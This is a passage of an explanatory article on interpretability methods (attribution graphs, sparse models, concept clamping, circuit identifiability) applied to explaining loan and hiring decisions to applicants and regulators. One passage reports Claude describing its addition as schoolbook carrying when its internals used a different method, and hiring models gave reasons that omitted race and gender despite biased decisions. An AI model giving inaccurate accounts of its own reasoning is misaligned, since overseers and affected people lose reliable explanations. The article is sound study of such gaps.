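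Another example is closer to a decision about a person. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked what else a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt did not name, and for another condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the other condition. They warn that this is a single textbook case.

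### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes through the model. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out its last digit, using a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together, "about 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features, so Claude's description did not match the method the researchers had found.

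The experiments mostly supported the graph. When the features for a final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic.

Addition also shows that features are hard to label. The 6-plus-9 feature was active in a scientific citation where the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A label that mentioned only arithmetic problems would therefore be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues first thought this feature represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but there are too many possible loan applications or CVs to test them all.

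### How well the graphs describe the real model

The error terms guarantee that a graph's output matches the model's, so a match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran the transcoder without error terms. In an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. They had left out easy prompts, where the original model was at least 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

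They also changed features and compared the effects in the original model with those in the version used for the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain from an applicant's details to a decision.

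Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model. Selecting successful cases is reasonable for research, but a lender can't explain only the decisions for which the method works.

### What changed in 2026

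Attribution graphs have become easier to make. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, making one takes a few seconds for an open model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Researchers have also extended them to models that process or generate images. People still do much of the interpretation. For example, the method in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

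Doubts about transcoders have grown. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested them against simplified MLP layers made from the model's own neurons. The transcoders imitated each layer's output about as well but were clearly worse at reproducing the whole model's predictions. The paper's subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders much better than neurons, but their neuron version simply set all low activations to zero. For a small model, it now seems sensible to try the neurons first.

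*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph mainly explains the substitute model. Two mechanisms can give the same output in every test even if the readable parts of one match nothing in the other. The paper argues that there is a similar problem with natural language autoencoders, a newer method that describes in words what a model represents.

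*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly. Its definition requires that an explanation correctly predict what happens when someone changes the model, and that the changes put the model in states its training prepared it for. The Anthropic experiments might not meet the second condition because they often set features to the negative of their normal values. JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so the model would not encounter such a state in normal use.

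### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to avoid much of the superposition from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading each concept across many neurons.

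On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for one task, closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes one activation that detects a quotation mark and another that records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

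A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had looked for is better evidence for an explanation than fitting known behaviour.

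A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ordinary ones. A typical credit-scoring model is tiny by comparison, so a lender might well have enough computing power for a sparse one, although the study tested only models of code. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark activation then changed which mark the ordinary model chose, but the effect was weaker in a second test.

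### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights of an ordinary network instead of its activations. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one pattern in its input (V_c) and writes one pattern to its output (U_c). Training minimizes the number of pieces each input needs, while requiring that the unneeded ones can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this requirement, it searches for the removals that change the output most.

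The first layer of the loan network splits into a debt piece, which computes *a*, and a postcode piece, which computes *b*. Z's refusal needs only the postcode piece. Either piece alone is enough for X's refusal, so a method that looks for the fewest pieces needed could keep one and mark the other as unneeded, hiding one of X's two reasons.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, so the method can describe computations that attribution graphs hold fixed.

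With only the needed pieces, the model lost much of its ability and predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Some combinations of the unneeded pieces were also unsafe to remove. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output had little to do with the original. The researchers think a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but for now an analyst can't safely tell an applicant that the pieces outside the explanation played no part.

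### Testing for one concept

People who suspect that a particular factor affected a decision can look for that factor in the network without reverse-engineering the whole network. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard way to find a *concept direction*. The analyst runs the network on two groups of inputs that differ in the concept, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get the direction.

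With a direction *u* of length 1, the analyst can remove the concept from any set of activations *h* in two ways:

erasing: h′ = h − (h · u) u

clamping: h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

Here h · u measures how strongly the concept is present. Erasing sets this value to zero, while clamping sets it to *m*, the midpoint between the two groups.

Suppose loan applicants with bad postcodes have average activations (*a*, *b*) of (0.5, 1), and the rest average (0.5, 0). The direction from the second average to the first is (0, 1), and the midpoint along it is 0.5. T is a new applicant with a debt gap of 0.6 and a postcode score of 0.

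| Applicant | (a, b) | Original | After erasing | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 1) | refusal | (1, 0), refusal | (1, 0.5), refusal |
| Z | (0, 1) | refusal | (0, 0), approval | (0, 0.5), approval |
| W | (0.5, 0.5) | refusal | (0.5, 0), approval | (0.5, 0.5), refusal |
| T | (0.6, 0) | approval | (0.6, 0), approval | (0.6, 0.5), refusal |

Clamping treats everyone as if they had the same middling postcode. This is fair in one sense, because only debt and income now distinguish the applicants. But the lender now refuses T, whose postcode was fine, and still refuses W, who would have got the loan with a better postcode. An analyst who used clamping to test whether W's postcode mattered would wrongly conclude that it didn't.

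The direction can also include more than the intended concept. If people with bad postcodes also had larger debt gaps, with averages of (0.7, 1) compared with (0.3, 0) for everyone else, the difference would be (0.4, 1). Removing that direction would also remove some information about debt. Using pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept helps avoid this.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict a concept from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. Suppose the lender sets the weight between *b* and the output to zero. The network still computes *b*, so a probe could identify everyone with a bad postcode, but no decision would depend on *b*. Sharkey and colleagues likewise note that probes detect correlations, not causes. A lender that found a "postcode" direction in its network would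 still have to alter it and check whether any decisions changed.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested this kind of intervention on language models that decide whom to interview for IT jobs. They used real CVs and changed only the name and pronouns, so the same CV appeared to come from a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

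These instructions worked well with short, simple prompts. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. Gaps in interview rates appeared, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

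The table shows the average gap between Black and white candidates across the four instructions, in percentage points, calculated from the study's published results. A positive number means that Black candidates were favoured.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta details | With Meta details, after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
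| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points with the Meta details. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. When the researchers asked for reasons as well as a decision, they found no mention of race or gender in the reasons given under any of the biased conditions they checked.

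For the last column, Karvonen and Marks clamped the directions for race and gender at every token and layer. They found these directions using a separate set of artificial prompts, and the method also worked on real CVs. Simply erasing the directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The averages make the result look slightly better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After clamping, Mistral's four race gaps ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates to 3.2 points in favour of white ones. With one of the instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Most gaps shrank a lot, but an employer should check the exact prompt it uses.

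Clamping also changed how many people got interviews. Without it, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates with the Meta details. With clamping, it accepted about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing the gap alone would more naturally have put both rates between 48% and 59%. The intervention must have affected something else, much as clamping the postcode affected T.

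In another test, the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Mistral's average gap was 7.6 points in favour of the Black colleges, and clamping changed it to about 1 point in favour of the mostly white ones. The race direction came from prompts that had nothing to do with colleges, so its effect here suggests that the model was inferring race, and not just responding to other things a college can signal, such as prestige or region.

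The researchers also tried using SAE features to predict which models would become biased. Models with more race or gender features among their most influential ones seemed to show larger gaps later, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

### What the hiring study establishes about causes

The name swaps already show that the perceived race or gender of a candidate caused some of the decisions, because only the names in the CVs changed. The clamping experiment adds evidence that most of this effect passed through the directions the researchers had found.

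These are average effects, so they don't show why a particular candidate was rejected. An average gap of zero doesn't rule out discrimination either, because race could help some candidates and hurt just as many others. To check one candidate's case, the employer can rerun the same CV and prompt with a different name. In one of the tests, changing the name and pronouns changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 CVs.

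If the decision stays the same, race may still have been one of two sufficient reasons, like X's postcode. To check, the employer would have to change the name together with other parts of the CV, such as a gap in employment.

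## Checking whether another analyst would reach the same answer

A supervisor who reads that one part of a network produced a refusal may ask a second analyst to check. Even with the loan network, both analysts can work competently and still name different parts, in which case the supervisor can't rely on either answer.

### Three circuits that fit the same two decisions

Suppose an analyst wants the smallest part of the first layer that reproduces the decisions on X and Y. The analyst tests each candidate by setting everything outside it to zero.

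| Activations kept | *r* for X | *r* for Y | Matches both decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | no |
| Only *a* | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Only *b* | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Both | 1 | 0 | yes |

Three candidates fit. Preferring the smallest rules out the pair, but leaves *a* (debt) and *b* (postcode) tied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that such a tie can be impossible to break. In its example, two units, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the output for every input. An analyst who prefers small circuits still has no basis for choosing between A and B. Any other preference that treats the two units alike also leaves them tied, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

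Further experiments can settle the question. Suppose the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but someone who thinks only B matters would predict 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only A matters, which leaves the explanation that includes both. In the loan network, the equivalent test is to copy X's *a* into Y's run. The result is a refusal, even though *b* is still 0.

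Checking another applicant is sometimes enough to rule out a circuit. Refusing W, whose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, requires both activations, so W's refusal rules out both of the smaller circuits.

The paper also shows that if at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. For a small credit model, an analyst can therefore keep adding cases until one explanation is left. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which tests will separate the explanations, especially if the redundant routes change from one input to the next. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Someone who had tested only X and Y would report that either activation is enough to reproduce the decisions.

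### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the kind of data available could determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each did the task perfectly on their own.

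The researchers then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. There are several ways to build "exclusive or" from simpler gates, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, about 536 interpretations matched each circuit's activations, for a total of roughly 45,500 across all circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 placements that passed every activation-swapping test, including some for each algorithm.

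As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different interpretation.

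Whether an explanation needs to be unique may depend on its use. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that works. A lender in the EU has less freedom, because it has to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and two incompatible accounts can't both describe that procedure correctly.

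These are toy networks, and the problem may be smaller in models trained on richer data. But the researchers reasonably reply that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can't list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but they can find one and then search for another that avoids it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the task of naming the person who receives something, using a search that penalised connections an earlier circuit had used.

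Researchers found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored the right name higher every time, even with all the other connections set to zero. The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined 2,351. Two analysts could each present a different circuit as the explanation, and both would have excellent test results.

It's less clear that the full model contains two independent mechanisms. When the team removed either circuit, the rest of the model did slightly worse than guessing, even though it still contained most of the other circuit. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere once one circuit is gone. X's case is different, because *b* can still produce the refusal by itself after *a* is removed.

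After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. Removing any one of these three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing one connection at a time would have missed all three.

Chen and colleagues also found that standard methods produced different circuits after changes that should be irrelevant. ACDC's circuit changed when they shuffled the order in which it visited attention heads within a layer, and EAP's changed when they replaced the names in the prompts with other names.

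They argue on theoretical grounds that alternative circuits should be expected. If the output depends on the sum of many small contributions, different sets of contributions can reach the same total, as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 do. The number of possible sets doubles with each added connection, and a decision with a comfortable margin needs only roughly the right total. The proof assumes that contributions add up in approximately this way, which may not be true everywhere in a real network.

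### How the test changes the score

Analysts can also disagree about the same circuit because they test it differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warned about this early on. They list six choices that an analyst has to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace whole components, single connections or whole paths
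- which values to put in their place
- which tokens to change
- whether to remove information or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues estimated that their 26-head circuit for the name task achieved 87% of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues retested it. When they replaced single connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing values at every token, rather than only at the tokens the circuit specified, lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices produced scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. If Wang and colleagues had seen such a result early on, they might have looked for a different circuit.

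Even the order of the arithmetic can change the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit scores it higher by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which is equivalent to dividing the totals, and this gave the lower result for their circuit too.

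The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit that is faithful on average may therefore poorly explain why a particular applicant was refused.

One of the study's examples shows why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two tiny transformers when values were replaced with zeros, but not when they were replaced with values from comparison prompts. One of these transformers calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One of its connections carries no useful information except each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so using a value from a comparison prompt changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas using a zero removes the position and makes the connection look essential.

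Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used a standard suited to comparison prompts, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Neither answer is wrong, because the analyst's choice of replacement value decides whether tracking positions is part of the task.

Some analysts keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any one of them, which can inflate scores even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of five small Pythia language models, this raised the accuracy of partial circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An auditor who sees a high score should ask which connections the analyst kept active.

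### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measures how far such choices would change a regulatory filing. It simulates analysts who study the same model, GPT-2 small, with the same software but different settings. The behaviour they study is again the name task.

Mahale varied seven things: the formula for scoring connections, the replacement values, the type of comparison prompt, the measure of a circuit's performance, the cut-off that determines the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment. One of the seven scoring formulas crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations.

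A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. The main version describes where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Of the 15,840 settings, 7,561 produced a statement.

| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
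| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. One attributes the behaviour to a large circuit mostly in the early layers, and the other to a small circuit mostly in the late layers.

The *flip rate* is the chance that two settings, picked at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

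The flip rate is the share of pairs of settings that produced different statements. It equals 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where N is the number of settings that produced a statement and n_c is how many produced statement *c*. If three of five analysts say "early" and two say "late", the sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and N(N − 1) is 20. The flip rate is therefore 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, which matches a direct count, since 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree.

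With thousands of settings, squaring each statement's share gives almost the same result. The squares of the nine shares in the table add up to about 0.268, so the flip rate is 73.2%. The highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%, if all nine were equally common.

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a statement is *filable*, meaning consistent enough to file. The provider lists the settings a competent analyst could defend and calculates the share of them that produce the most common statement. That share must be at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The share was 41.1%, so the statement failed at all three.

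Vaguer statements also failed. The least detailed statement for an affected person had only two possible answers, and 72.9% of the settings gave the more common one. Standardising just one choice would not solve the problem either. The flip rate would still be 59.4% if every analyst used the same performance measure, and it would stay above 70% if they instead standardised any one of the other six choices.

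### How far to trust the 73%

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The cut-off rule selected circuits with 10 to 10,000 connections. A third of the statements came from circuits with 10 connections, and over a quarter from circuits with 10,000. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 will get different size labels wherever they are in the network, and they can share at most 0.1% of their combined connections. This helps explain why the median overlap between pairs in the experiment was only 4%.

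When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same size had a flip rate of 42%, so the discovered circuits carry some information about the model. Without this control, random circuits misleadingly looked more consistent than discovered ones (a flip rate of 68%, compared with 73%), because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always gets the same description.

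With size held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed, so size can't explain all of the disagreement. Mahale had set 20% as the threshold for a high flip rate. The 27% is an average across sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, while 34–58% of pairs disagreed at each smaller size.

Many of the small circuits may not have worked. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other name, as is usual for this task, the lowest average is barely better than chance. A careful analyst would not file a circuit that performed so poorly, so removing such circuits before comparing statements would be a fairer test. It would probably also lower the overall flip rate.

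The discarded settings also affect the result. In 52.3% of cases, the cut-off rule accepted no circuit. It rejected 78% of the settings that measured how well a circuit works by itself, but only 0.3% of those that measured how much damage removing the circuit does. The second group therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving statements, although it made up only a quarter of the original settings.

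However, the experiment covers only options in one software library. It leaves out optimal ablation, for example, which a competent analyst could also justify using.

The study also covers only one task and one model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. Mahale planned a replication on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and fixed the criteria for success in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared. No other replication seems to have followed. The study is good evidence that an analyst's settings can reverse a claim about where in GPT-2 a behaviour takes place, but the 73% figure is much weaker evidence of how often two careful analysts of a credit model would disagree.

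### Different circuits, one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. If so, two analysts could list different connections without disagreeing about how the model works.

The study used a simple copying task. Each prompt contained a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and the model should continue with "D". The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each kind of prompt in each of the five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

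In the largest model, circuits from separate runs on the same word-frequency band overlapped by only about 39%, and circuits from different bands overlapped by about 37% on average. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap between bands is only weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one band. Adding these to the connections shared by all five conditions improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

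In another test, the researchers copied activations at the last word from a run in one band into a run in another. At the best layer in each of the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

These tests need to be able to detect when computations differ, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to use a memorised table. Direct tests confirmed that six of the models used separate components for the two rules. In these six, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

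Mahale's reply is that circuits with the same function should succeed and fail on the same prompts. In the GPT-2 experiment, pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts about whether they got the answer right. Some agreement is due to chance, because two circuits that are usually right will often be right together. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

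A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale reports 0.015, which implies that about 59.7% agreement would be expected by chance. The circuits therefore agreed barely more often than unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would.

This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't refute the other study. The small circuits that could barely do the task would have a kappa near 0 whatever the model was doing, because their errors are close to random. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the accurate circuits, which is stronger evidence, but those circuits made few errors to compare.

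The same correction weakens one of the other study's results. Its circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The activation swaps and the tests of shared connections are better evidence that the circuits perform a common computation.

The two studies also tested different things, so both results could be correct for their own experiments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly changed the words in the prompts and kept the method fixed, and nearly all its circuits performed well. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that performed badly.

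Other tasks give less reason to expect a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the pairs of circuits they tested worked on each other's prompts. The overlap between two circuits did not predict this well. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that failed in both directions and 54% for pairs that worked in both. Analysts who find different circuits should therefore run each circuit on the other's prompts before deciding whether they disagree.

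The kind of statement an analyst files may matter as much as the circuit. Mahale's main statements describe location and size, but a supervisor who wants to know a system's "general logic" would care more about the steps in its computation. In the copying task, the heads that find the earlier sequence and copy the next word appeared mostly among the shared connections. An explanation of those steps might therefore change less when the settings change than one that names layers. Nobody seems to have measured this for a regulatory statement, and the tiny networks studied by Méloux and colleagues also allowed many different accounts of the steps.

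### When everyone agrees on a wrong answer

Analysts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose ten analysts study X's refusal by replacing one activation at a time. No single change reverses the decision, so all ten report that neither debt nor postcode mattered. Their statement is false, but their flip rate is 0 and the statement would pass Mahale's rule at any tolerance.

The rule also depends on which settings the provider lists. Mahale requires a published source for every setting, which makes it harder to invent convenient ones, but the provider can still leave out any that don't suit it. A supervisor could reduce this risk by choosing some of the settings itself.

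Another useful check is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they used a common statistical procedure that did not correct for the large number of tests, they found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. The neural network equivalent of the salmon is a copy with random weights, which Adebayo and colleagues had already used to test explanations of images.

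The paper suggests repeating the analysis on B random copies and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. In one test, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. They did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better on the trained network than on 100 random copies. The review's words already carry much of this information, and random layers can pass it on.

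### A checklist for an auditor

1. Ask for the exact claim, the cases it covers, the comparison cases and the replacement values. Check whether the analyst chose them before seeing the results.
2. Check that the circuit performs the task clearly better than guessing with only its own connections running. Look at individual cases as well as the average.
3. Have someone else repeat the analysis with other defensible settings, including a different performance measure and different replacement values. Ask what share of the settings led to the same statement and how many produced no result.
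4. Compare circuits of similar size, and compare their agreement with that of random circuits of the same size.
5. If two analysts find different circuits, run each circuit on the other's cases. Then look for a case or an intervention on which the two explanations predict different outcomes.
6. Change suspected parts together as well as one at a time, both by removing them from a refused case and by adding them to an approved one.
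7. Repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights.
8. If several explanations still fit, ask the provider to report all of them, or to claim only what they have in common.

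## Writing a disclosure the evidence can support

Once an analyst has properly tested the loan network, X needs a letter explaining the result in plain language, and a supervisor needs an entry in a technical file. A sentence that is appropriate in one document can be false or useless in the other.

### Matching duties to evidence

The table assumes that the network's score alone decided X's refusal. The last column gives the strongest sentence the evidence would then support.

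| Duty | Question to answer | Kind of part | Method | Check before writing | Strongest sentence about X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notice | What were the principal reasons? | Inputs | Shapley values or integrated gradients, with a stated comparison group | Each reason counted towards the refusal, and no principal reason is missing | "Debt relative to income; location of home" |
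| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); California's rules | How did the system use this person's data to reach the result? | Inputs and how they combined | Counterfactual tests | Rerun the real system with inputs changed alone and together | "Your debt relative to your income was enough for a refusal, and so was your postcode" |
| AI Act, Article 86; Colorado SB 26-189 | What role did the system play? (Article 86 adds the main elements of the decision) | The whole system, and the decisive inputs | Review of the case file, plus counterfactual tests | Find out whether an employee could depart from the score | "The score decided the refusal, based on your debt, income and postcode" |
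| AI Act, Annex IV | What is the system's general logic? | Components, circuits and concepts | Reading the weights of a small model; patching and circuit searches in a large one | Repeat with other defensible settings and compare with random circuits of the same size | "The postcode can cause a refusal by itself, through unit *b*" |
| Dispute over a stated reason | Did this factor affect this decision? | Inputs and activations in this case | Reruns, and patching in both directions | A second analyst tests the factors alone and together | "Replacing *a* and *b* with Y's values reverses the refusal; replacing only one does not" |

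The lender owes X personally only information about inputs, reasons or the role of the whole system, so X could get a complete answer without learning that units *a* and *b* exist. Circuits become relevant when a supervisor audits the network, or when someone doubts a stated reason and changing the inputs can't resolve the doubt. For example, a hiring model might infer race from a college's name, and an employer can't easily remove that clue without removing other information about the candidate.

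*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also matches methods to audiences. It assigns the study of circuits to researchers and calls it "not yet a compliance instrument". That assessment seems right for large language models, but it is too cautious for a small credit model, where an analyst can patch every unit in an afternoon.

Górski points to a further duty for consumer lenders in the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) entitles applicants to a clear explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. The duty applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The wording resembles the GDPR's, and the same counterfactual tests would support the explanation.

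A lender that retrains its model regularly should also check whether the reasons it gives depend on the retraining. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) uses 100 models that differ in their random seeds, and measures how far their SHAP rankings agree with a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here *m* is the number of models and *n* the number of inputs. To get S, the analyst adds up each input's ranks across the models, subtracts the average total from each input's total, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose two of three models rank debt first, postcode second and income third, and the other swaps debt and postcode. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, and S is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. W is 168/216, or about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

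If W is low, applicants might get different reasons after a routine update. X's notice can still be incorrect when W is high, because the lender could list too few inputs even if the models all rank them the same way.

### Three letters to X

The shortest letter the lender could send is "A neural network assessed your data." This is also true of Y, who got the loan. It leaves out which data counted and how they led to a refusal, so X has nothing to check or contest.

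A second draft might read "We refused your loan because of your debt." This is clear and specific, and the debt gap was enough for a refusal. But most people would take it to mean that less debt would have led to approval, which is false. The draft also leaves out the postcode, which would breach the US rule against omitting a principal reason and, in the EU, would misdescribe the procedure the lender actually applied.

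The evidence supports something longer:

> Our automated system refused your application, and no employee reviewed it. Your debt (3) was higher than your income (2), and your postcode score was 1. Either of these was enough for refusal, so improving only one would not have changed the result. We would have approved the loan if, for example, your debt had been 2.4 and your postcode score 0.5.

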